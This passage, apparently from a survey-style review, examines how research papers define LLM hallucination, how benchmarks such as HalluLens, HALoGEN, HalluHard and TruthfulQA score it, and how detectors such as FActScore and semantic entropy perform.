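If every answer that isn't correct counts as a hallucination, model B is slightly worse, with 55 to A's 50. If only confident errors count, B is much better, with 15 to 50. The definition therefore matters to a hospital or law firm deciding which model to buy. In Kim and colleagues' audit, 55 of the 91 papers treat all incorrect output alike.

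In their own experiment, 98 per cent of the failed questions were labelled hallucinations when the instructions asked only for an answer. Adding one instruction that permitted "I don't know" reduced this to 68 per cent, although the answers to the original questions had not changed. Two teams using the same models and questions could therefore report very different rates because one of them had tried an extra prompt.

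Comparisons between figures from different papers usually fail, but comparisons within a single study are safer because the same annotators apply the same definition to every system. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* recommends that researchers state what they checked the output against, whether they counted unsupported claims as hallucinations or only contradicted ones, and how finely they divided the errors. Standard forms for reporting human evaluations exist, but only one of the 61 papers in that review had used one.

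Automatic judging won't by itself make researchers' definitions of hallucination consistent. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation fell from 70 to 44 per cent, while the number of papers using a language model as the judge rose from 0 to 40. A judge model can apply one definition to thousands of answers at little cost, but teams that write different definitions into their prompts will still get different hallucination rates.

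## How far the categories shaped benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models. If the surveys' categories matter in practice, they should affect how researchers build benchmarks. In order of increasing influence, a benchmark's designers can *cite* a survey, *name* its categories, *build* separate tasks for each category, or *score* models on each one. Scoring models on each category affects both what the designers test and what readers conclude from the results.

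A survey can't have influenced a benchmark that already existed. A benchmark's use of the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" is only weak evidence that a survey influenced it, because Maynez and colleagues used those words in 2020, two years before Ji's survey.

### From citing to scoring

TruthfulQA dates from 2021, before any of the nine surveys, and in this case the benchmark influenced the categories. Bang and colleagues point out that Zhang's and Huang's surveys both list it as a test of factual hallucination.

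Several later benchmarks divide their material by type of task instead of type of error. *HaluEval*, released in May 2023 when only Ji's survey existed, tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in a text. According to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), it has 5,000 ChatGPT answers labelled by people and 30,000 automatically generated samples for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. *aiXamine* (2025) explains that each prompt contains either correct or hallucinated material, and the score is the share that the model classifies correctly. ChatGPT scored 62.59 per cent on question answering.

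*RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 annotated responses from retrieval-augmented generation. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists RAGTruth's three tasks as question answering, turning data into text, and summarising news. The annotators marked both conflicts with the supplied text and statements it didn't support, which Ji's two terms also cover, but the tasks don't separate these two kinds of error. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) consists of short factual questions and has no error categories. It grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

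Huang's vocabulary has spread further than Ji's in newer work. Bang and colleagues complain that many papers now use the term "factuality hallucination", and give HaluEval 2.0, a 2024 benchmark with questions from five fields, as an example. *HalluDial* (2024), a collection of 146,856 dialogue samples, cites Huang's survey. *HalluScan* (2026) sorts hallucinations into factual, faithfulness and instruction hallucination. The first two are Huang's main types, and the third corresponds to instruction inconsistency, which Huang classes as a subtype of faithfulness.

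A benchmark can also score by category while borrowing little more than the terms from the surveys. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model rates each response from 0 to 100 for either intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. But its definition of intrinsic hallucination includes errors of reasoning and interpretation, and it defines extrinsic hallucination as any addition that a reader can't infer from the source. These definitions are meant for the paper's own experiments, not to settle the terminology.

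Three more benchmarks use their own schemes. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) cites Ji's and Zhang's surveys as evidence that models hallucinate, and sorts errors by what the training data contained. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) aligns its definition with HalluLens and cites neither Ji's survey nor Huang's. *HalluWorld* (Liu, 2026) tests models in artificial worlds where the correct answer follows from the rules.

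| Benchmark | Released | How it divides its tasks | Highest degree of survey influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021 | Questions about misconceptions | None possible |
| *HaluEval* | May 2023 | By task | Naming at most |
| *RAGTruth* | January 2024 | By task | Naming at most |
| HaluEval 2.0 | 2024 | By field of knowledge | Naming (factuality hallucination) |
| *HalluDial* | June 2024 | Finding, locating and explaining errors in dialogue | Citing, at least |
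| SimpleQA | 2024 | Short questions only | Naming at most |
| HALoGEN | January 2025 | Nine uses, some of which call for a refusal | Citing |
| HalluLens | April 2025 | Extrinsic and intrinsic | Scoring, with revised definitions |
| HalluHard | February 2026 | Law, research, medicine, coding | Indirect, through HalluLens |
| *HalluScan* | May 2026 | Factual, faithfulness, instruction | Naming, at least |
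| HalluWorld | May 2026 | By type of artificial world | Naming at most |
| *Target-Aware Curation* | October 2026 | Extrinsic and intrinsic | Scoring, with its own definitions |

These twelve benchmarks are well known or recent, not a random sample, so the proportions mean little. Still, the only two that clearly score by category both use altered definitions of the categories.

### HalluLens and its three new tasks

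HalluLens shows the categories' influence most clearly. Bang and colleagues keep Ji's two categories but revise their definitions, and assemble a group of tests for each. They wrote new tasks only for extrinsic hallucination, which they thought no existing benchmark measured adequately.

The first task, PreciseWikiQA, consists of 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Public test questions tend to end up in training data, so the software writes new ones for each evaluation:

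1. It sorts good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty. The measure is harmonic centrality, which is high if a reader could reach the page from many others in a few clicks. Bang's team assume that well-connected subjects also turn up more often in training data.
2. It draws 500 pages from each level and picks one section of each page at random.
3. A language model writes a question about the section. In a separate step, the model answers the question from the same section.
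4. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the model writes another question. The software also discards questions whose answers run to more than ten words.

The team checked a sample of the reference answers and found that 97.2 per cent were correct. The standard deviation of scores across three separately generated sets averaged about one percentage point, so new questions don't seem to make the results unstable.

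A judge model then decides whether each response is a refusal and, if not, whether it is correct. Let $r$ be the share of questions that the tested model refuses, and $h$ the share of its remaining answers that are wrong. HalluLens calls $h$ the hallucination rate. The shares of all questions that the model answers correctly and wrongly are then

$$c = (1-r)(1-h), \qquad w = (1-r)\,h.$$

HalluLens reports $r$, $h$ and $c$ but not $w$, which is easy to calculate and changes how the results should be interpreted. The table gives all four for six of the 13 models, along with results from the other two tasks. All figures are percentages, and the models are from 2024.

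| Model | Refused ($r$) | Wrong when it answered ($h$) | Correct ($c$) | Wrong, of all questions ($w$) | LongWiki F1 | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 53 | 43 | 76 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 27 | 32 | 12 | 62 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 56 | 19 | 24 | 59 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 9 | 8 | 51 | 13 |
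| Mistral 7B | 8 | 81 | 17 | 75 | 46 | 86 |

GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B have about the same official hallucination rate. But per hundred questions, GPT-4o gives 43 wrong answers and Llama 3.1 8B gives 8, the fewest of all 13 models, because it answers very few of them. Even with an agreed definition of hallucination, then, which model hallucinates less depends on whether wrong answers are divided by questions asked or by questions answered.

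The second task, LongWiki, asks for at least a paragraph, for example on the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. There are 250 prompts, all about subjects in the five easier levels, since models would refuse too many of the obscure ones. A model splits each response into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. If a response contains $N$ claims and Wikipedia supports $S$ of them, its scores are

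$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{32},\,1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A response with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision $P$ of 80 per cent. Its recall $R$ is only 50 per cent because the quota is 32 supported claims, so its $F_1$ is 62 per cent. The quota stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, but it also means that the main score rewards saying more. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Llama 3.1 405B (65 per cent against 57) but a lower $F_1$, because it made fewer supported claims.

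The third task, NonExistentRefusal, asks about things that don't exist, and the score is the share of questions the model answers as if they do. For 8,000 of the questions, the software swaps words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checks that the result isn't in a database. "Penapis lusitanica" is one of the invented animal names. For another 1,950, two language models invent businesses, events or products, and a third combines their suggestions.

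All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the invented businesses and products. One sentence in the discussion reverses this, but the scores are clear. But a refusal doesn't always show that a model recognised the name as false. Google's Gemma models declined every question about a non-existent medicine because they decline questions about real medicines too.

Models rank differently on the three tasks. GPT-4o came first on LongWiki and tenth on the task about invented things. This suggests that extrinsic hallucination, even under a single definition, involves several abilities that need separate scores. Bang and colleagues also found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models much as SimpleQA does, so their new standard of judging answers against the training data made little difference to the ranking on short questions.

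HalluLens uses three existing tests for intrinsic hallucination. The first is a summarisation leaderboard run by the software company Vectara, where GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent in December 2024. Models did much worse on the second, FaithEval, which supplies documents that lack the answer, contradict one another or contradict common knowledge. The third, ANAH 2.0, labels sentences as contradictory if they conflict with a reference document and as unverifiable if the document does not support them. HalluLens counts both as intrinsic, although the two labels are close to the intrinsic and extrinsic categories in Ziwei Ji's 2022 survey. Ji also worked on ANAH 2.0.

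### The criticism of TruthfulQA

Besides classing TruthfulQA as a test of factuality, Bang and colleagues criticise how it scores answers. This criticism matters whatever one calls the errors.

TruthfulQA is often used as a multiple-choice test. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, the software adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities,

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

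and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. The sum depends on more than truth. An option in the model's usual tone gets a higher score, and each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage.

Bang's team tested Llama 3.1 405B on TruthfulQA, then let it answer freely the questions it had failed. They thought it might have been factually correct on more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test. Asked who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", the model replied that people often credit Sigmund Freud but that there is no solid evidence he said it. The model failed this question, although TruthfulQA's answer is nearly the same: nobody knows who said it.

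Other reference answers are questionable. TruthfulQA's reference answer is that "WIKI" doesn't stand for anything, while the model's answer was that the word comes from Hawaiian. Some accepted answers amount to refusals, such as "I have no comment". One answer, that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia, was wrong for a time after Thailand decriminalised it.

The free answers show that the multiple-choice score poorly predicts what a model would tell a user. They don't establish that the options the model chose were true, so the count of 200 is more an upper limit on the benchmark's mistakes than a measurement of them. The faults are serious for anyone using TruthfulQA to compare current models, particularly because its questions have probably been in training data for years.

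### HalluLens at second hand

Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, published four months after HalluLens, describes the benchmark as sorting hallucinations into factual, ethical, logical, temporal and task-specific ones, and labelling each instance by category, severity and grounding. None of this matches the tasks, metrics or scores that Bang and colleagues report. They have two categories, and because HalluLens generates new extrinsic questions for each evaluation, it has no fixed set of instances to label. A temporal category would also contradict their argument, since they don't count outdated facts as hallucinations.

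The five headings do match Cossio's own, which include ethical violations, logical inconsistencies, temporal disorientation and task-specific hallucinations. He seems to have attributed his own scheme to HalluLens. The next entry in his list misdescribes FActScore, a test built on biographies, as a test of summaries. Cossio also says that CodeHaluEval, a benchmark for code, sorts errors into Zhang's three kinds of conflict. If so, it would be the most direct use of Zhang's categories in any benchmark, but his account alone is not enough to rely on.

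*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) swaps the two HalluLens categories, defining intrinsic hallucination by the training data and extrinsic hallucination by the input. It classes made-up citations as extrinsic because no supplied source contains them. HalluLens would also class them as extrinsic, but because the training data doesn't contain them. A paper can therefore use a benchmark's category names and reach the right label with the definitions reversed, which is another reason to treat shared names as weak evidence of influence.

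### Tracing errors to the training data

Ravichander and colleagues also use training data, but to explain hallucinations instead of defining them. In HALoGEN a hallucination is a statement that conflicts with established knowledge or that the supplied text doesn't support. Having found one, they search collections of training text and assign it a type:

- *Type A*: the correct fact was in the training data, and the model still got it wrong.
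- *Type B*: the training data contained the false statement, or contained a true one that is misleading out of context.
- *Type C*: the training data contained neither.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. One example is saying that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, as conspiracy sites claim, when news reports correctly say Hawaii. HalluLens wouldn't call a Type B error a hallucination, because some of the training data supports it.

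HALoGEN has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, including writing code, summarising articles and finding scientific references. A program breaks each response into small units and checks each unit against a suitable source, such as the official index of Python packages. Across roughly 150,000 responses from 14 models, the results varied greatly by task. GPT-4's hallucination score was 4 per cent for package names and 86 per cent for a set of yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, senators and flight routes.

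In three of the uses, the model should refuse, and models varied there too. GPT-4 refused every request to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lifetimes didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When the prompt asked for references supporting a false claim, GPT-4 supplied them 48 per cent of the time, and a third of those references didn't exist.

The causes differed by task. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was usually in their training text (Type A). The imaginary meetings were seldom Type B, since the two names rarely appeared in the same document. But many made-up Python packages did appear in training text (28 of 73 for OLMo and 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B).

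The package figures have two weaknesses. Only OLMo, among the eight models compared, had public training data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched likely substitutes for the other seven. Some of the packages counted as hallucinated are also real. One is `rest_framework`, the name programmers use to import a popular tool that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. The paper mentions such mismatches as one reason the names appear in training text, but in those cases the better conclusion is that the checker misclassified real packages.

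They use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" only for summaries, and credit the terms to Maynez and colleagues, not to a survey. Of 100 hallucinated statements from the better summarising models, 83 misreported the article (intrinsic) and 17 added something from outside it (extrinsic). Maynez and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020, with extrinsic hallucinations in well over half of summaries and intrinsic ones in about a fifth.

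Maynez's team counted summaries, while Ravichander's counted statements. The older models had also learnt from BBC introductions that were full of additions, whereas the newer ones were just asked to summarise. OLMo, one of the weaker models, produced 11 of the 17 additions. The change is plausible, but it rests on only 100 statements. Still, the comparison shows that the old division can reveal differences that a single hallucination rate would hide.

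### What designers need to score

Most of the choices in these benchmarks come from the practical need to give a judge something to compare an answer with. SimpleQA meets this need by using only questions with one short, undisputed answer that shouldn't change over time. Such answers are easy to score, but they are also easy to find with a search engine. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached 95.1 per cent with web search. About 3 per cent of the questions are faulty, so the test can show little further improvement in models that can search.

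Refusals are the best evidence that scoring needs shaped benchmarks more than the surveys did. The Ji, Zhang and Huang surveys classify hallucinations, so they have no category for an answer that makes no claim, but anyone who scores a model has to decide how to grade "I don't know". SimpleQA gives it a separate grade, HALoGEN includes tasks in which refusing is the only right response, and HalluLens measures refusals in all three of its new tasks. Even within extrinsic hallucination, HalluLens divides its tasks by form into short answers, long answers and refusals.

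Tests that supply a document fit the surveys better, because they measure what Huang calls faithfulness. But companies had their own reasons to want them. A company that sells document search, for example, needs such a test whether or not a survey has named the errors. The news company NewsBreak built *RAGTruth* with the University of Illinois, on the grounds that retrieval had become a main remedy for hallucination and that developers needed to measure the remaining errors. Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether answers stay within a long supplied document.

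The surveys may have helped researchers see these tests as parts of one problem, an influence that wouldn't show up in the design of any single benchmark. Product and scoring needs explain the benchmarks' tasks and scores better than the surveys' categories do.

RAGTruth is still used in 2026, mainly to test detectors. Its human labels apply to specific responses from older models, such as Llama 2, so it can't show how often a current model misreports a document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* had to use those original responses because new ones would have had no labels.

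For HalluHard, a more recent benchmark, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to give a source for each factual claim. In every field except coding, a judge then looks up the sources, reads the full text where necessary, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. The table shows the average over all four fields and, for the research questions, how often each part of the check failed.

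| Model | Hallucination rate, all fields | Research: source wrong | Research: claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong sources, but the models still attached many claims to papers that didn't support them. Gemini 3 Pro, which the team tested only without search, had a rate of 61.9 per cent. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 88 per cent of the time on whether a source supported a claim, so small differences between models shouldn't be given much weight.

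HalluHard's score also differs from its definition of hallucination. Fan's team adopt the HalluLens definition but ask models for sources instead of checking long answers against Wikipedia, which doesn't contain everything a model has learnt. If a model states a fact correctly from its training but cites the wrong paper for it, HalluHard counts the claim as a hallucination, even though it isn't one under the definition. The rates are best read as measuring how reliably models cite sources, which matters a great deal to a lawyer or a doctor.

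Recent benchmark designers also disagree about which errors to include. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, while *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* counts errors of reasoning about a source as intrinsic hallucination.

Liu starts from this inconsistency. In HalluWorld, the designer specifies everything that is true in an artificial world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority if two conflict. The software can then label hallucinations without a human annotator or a search through training data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* proposed something close to this, so the argument over definitions shaped this benchmark, though the surveys' categories did not. The leading models made almost no errors about things they could observe directly. They had more trouble tracking changes over several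 steps and predicting the effects of actions, and in tests in a computer terminal they often failed to recognise when to decline to answer.

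## Surveys of hallucination detection and claim checking

Hallucination detection is meant to help a reader decide whether to trust a single answer, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model hallucinates over many questions. Some detection methods compare the answer with outside evidence, as a human fact-checker would. Others look for signs that the model was uncertain.

### How the surveys sort the methods

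*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos came out in 2022, before ChatGPT. Yuxia Wang and colleagues describe it as a survey of the fact-checking pipeline. Their own 2024 survey covers pipelines for checking model output and divides them into three parts. A claim processor extracts the statements worth checking, a retriever finds evidence, and a verifier labels each statement true or false. Some of the systems they compare only find errors, while others also rewrite the false claims.

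Huang and colleagues again use their two categories, separating detectors for factuality from detectors for faithfulness. Lamba and colleagues sort detectors by the stage of a model's lifecycle at which the signal of hallucination appears. Alansari and Luqman cite many recent detectors that use a model's attention maps or internal states, which do not fit into a pipeline of claims and evidence.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

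The usual method for long answers comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people and scored each biography in four steps:

1. *Split.* A model breaks the text into atomic claims, and a person corrects the list. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims each. Scoring whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.
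2. *Find evidence.* The annotator looks for each claim in the English Wikipedia.
3. *Judge.* The annotator labels the claim supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. *Aggregate.* The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

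A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the requests it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5. ChatGPT declined 14 per cent of the requests, but these don't lower its score. Omissions don't lower the score either. One biography of Mary I of England was accurate but left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

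Min and colleagues chose the word "supported" because they think the truth of a claim should depend on a source that users trust. But a true claim then counts as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it. They examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, and annotators could reject seven of them only after reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention the claim. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which may well be true. FActScore therefore groups claims that contradict the source with claims that add to it, which Ji and colleagues had kept separate.

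SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. As Bang and colleagues describe it, GPT-3.5 splits the answer into individual facts and checks each one against search results, which allows for recent events. The final score also includes recall, measured against the number of facts that people would want in an answer. *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual, went back to Wikipedia to save money and reports that this made very little difference. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82, so the choice of source mattered more for the claims that a checker is supposed to catch.

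Each of the four steps can be divided into smaller ones. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) lists eight, from splitting the answer to rewriting it. A claim such as "It does not have a king" cannot be checked until someone replaces "it" with "Canada". Evidence can also support only part of a claim. For example, a page that lists Elon Musk as the chief executive of SpaceX does not show whether he founded it.

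Ten annotators reviewed 94 ChatGPT answers containing 661 claims worth checking, with five automatically retrieved pieces of evidence for each claim. For a third of the claims, this evidence wasn't enough and the annotators had to search for more themselves.

Apart from known hallucinations, only answers for which an automatic version of FActScore rated less than 20 per cent of the claims as supported were kept. Annotators later reviewed 55 of these low-scoring answers and classed only 24 as false.

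### Errors that cancel out

Yuxia Wang's survey warns that automatic fact-checkers are unreliable, citing *Factcheck-Bench*. The best checker in that benchmark, GPT-4 with evidence from Google, reached an F1 of 0.63 at finding false claims, and PerplexityAI reached 0.53. These figures date from 2023 and don't describe current checkers, but any checker can be unreliable.

Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are false, and that a checker flags 21 claims, of which 13 really are false.

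| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false claims | 13 | 7 |
| 80 true claims | 8 | 72 |

Precision $P$ is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall $R$ is the share of false claims that the checker flags:

$$P = \frac{13}{21} \approx 0.62, \qquad R = \frac{13}{20} = 0.65, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \approx 0.63.$$

The checker's estimated error rate of 21 per cent is close to the true rate of 20 per cent because its mistakes nearly cancel out: it missed 7 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged 8 true claims. The estimate is a good measure of the model's overall accuracy, but deleting the flagged claims would remove those 8 true claims and leave the 7 false ones.

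The good answer is also partly luck. This checker catches 65 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. If those rates stay the same for a model whose true error rate is $p$, the reported rate is

$$0.65p + 0.10(1-p) = 0.10 + 0.55p.$$

True error rates of 5, 20 and 50 per cent would be measured as about 13, 21 and 38 per cent. The models would still rank in the same order, but the best would look much worse than it is and the worst much better. As models improve, false alarms make up a growing share of the reported errors.

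Min and colleagues ran into this problem when they automated their score. They claim that the automatic score differs from the human one by less than 2 percentage points. The table gives the scores from several automatic methods. In the fourth row, a claim counts as supported only if both LLaMA and a word-by-word check against the source accept it.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
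|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Tossing a coin for each claim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA with retrieved passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| The same with a second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, random guessing came closer to the human score than LLaMA with retrieved passages did. No method stayed within 2 points of the human score for all three systems, so the claim of that accuracy holds only if one already knows which method suits which system. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is imperfect on individual judgements. They report that ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims but tended to accept unsupported ones. The LLaMA method with the second check made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and cancelled out.

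Newer judges seem to do better on at least some tasks. HalluHard's judge agrees with people 88 per cent of the time, and the imaginary checker is right about 85 of its 100 claims. But far more of the claims in HalluHard are unsupported, so a similar accuracy gives a higher F1. If 40 in every 100 are unsupported, a judge that is wrong about 12 of the 100 has an F1 of at least 0.82. The HalluHard judge's task is also easier in one respect, because the answer being checked names the source to look in.

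### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Claim checking takes many searches and model calls. Uncertainty methods use no outside evidence. The best known is *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It is based on the idea that a model that is guessing will give different answers when asked the same question again.

The software asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Dulce of Barcelona" and "His mother was Dulce, from Barcelona" belong in one group despite the different wording. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

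$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Say a model answers the question about Afonso II's mother with Urraca six times, Dulce three times and Matilda once. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30. A user who sees 0.90 has reason to doubt the answer, although the score belongs to the question and casts as much doubt on Dulce as on Urraca.

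If the model answers Urraca all ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as a popular misconception. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detectors, including one that measures how much a model's internal activity varies over ten answers. That detector did worse than chance on TruthfulQA, because the model's internal activity varied little when it repeated a myth.

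Researchers disagree on how to classify semantic entropy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* calls it a white-box method, one that needs access to the model's probabilities or internal states. *When Answers Stray from Questions* calls it black-box. The calculation above needs only the text of the answers, but another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. This difference matters more than the label to someone choosing a detector, because many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

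Sampling ten answers also costs ten times as much as giving one. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore use a single answer. For each token, they calculate how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They take the mean $\bar h$ and the maximum $h_{\max}$ of these token entropies and compare both with a collection of answers known to be good:

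$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in the good answers with entropy of at most $z$. If the new answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 80 per cent of these tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 95 per cent, the score is about 0.87. Villani and colleagues report that the score did about as well as methods that sample several answers, across eight sets of questions and ten models. Someone still has to decide which answers count as good, and Villani and colleagues leave the definition of hallucination to that person.

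*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to train hallucination detectors on labelled false statements as well as correct ones. In its idealised setting, a detector trained only on correct statements faces a problem equivalent to identifying a language from examples, which mathematicians have long known to be hard. Adding labelled false statements makes reliable detection possible. The result concerns what a detector can eventually learn and does not establish how many examples it would need in practice.

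### Testing the detectors

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are hallucinations. Many used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries, and labelled an answer a hallucination if it shared too few words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this labelling affected the results.

Its experiment used about 11,600 questions from three collections and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It scored six detectors twice, once against ROUGE labels and once against labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table averages results across the three collections.

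| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the wording is) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore (spread of internal states) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
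| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Eigenscore beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels but loses to it on both with the judge's labels, so a researcher relying on ROUGE could easily have picked the wrong method. In the paper's table, three of the six methods did slightly or clearly better on Llama with the judge's labels, which contradicts its conclusion that performance drops steeply for all methods.

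The headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9 per cent, also needs correcting. It is for perplexity as a detector on Mistral's answers to one collection, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage divides the loss by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31 per cent. That is still serious, because the detector lost three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

Three annotators per answer checked both kinds of label on 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40 per cent of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74 per cent of those the judge labelled as hallucinations. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it exaggerates how bad ROUGE is on ordinary answers. The judge isn't neutral either, because the experiment counts every refusal, such as "I don't know", as a hallucination. Refusals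 would count as hallucinations under few of the surveys' definitions.

Length explains part of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, even when they were correct, and Eigenscore correlates strongly with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). A detector that in effect measures length will therefore seem to find hallucinations. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised AUROC on one collection from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing their content.

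Even with the judge's labels, response length detected hallucinations fairly well. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of several responses scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732, a small improvement for a method that has to compare the meaning of every answer.

### What the 2026 tests found

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different flaw in the test questions. Four of their six collections, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, supply ready-made correct and false answers as part of the input, so a detector can pick up differences in how people or programs worded the two answers. A simple text comparison with no access to the model scored 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

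They conclude that most detectors perform close to chance when the test contains no clues to the answer. The exceptions were classifiers trained on labelled examples of a model's internal states. On HaluBench, where models answer freely, DRIFT and an older classifier called SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, while most methods that need no labels scored below 0.7.

*PARALLAX* overstates some of its findings. It claims that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. It describes the text comparison as no better than chance on freely written answers, yet the same table lists a score of 0.77 for it on HaluBench. It also tests semantic entropy only through classifiers that try to predict the entropy from internal states, so their poor scores don't show that sampling and grouping answers fails. The finding about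 HaluEval is better supported, because DRIFT's score fell so far when the input changed.

Trained classifiers generalize poorly to subjects they weren't trained on. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, the classifier SAPLMA scored 82 per cent AUROC on biomedical questions with the model Qwen3-14B when it had trained on such questions, but only 55 when it had trained on general knowledge. The paper's proposed method, which removes the part of the answer's internal representation that points in the same direction as the question's, scored 78 and 77 in the same two settings. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, with one random seed.

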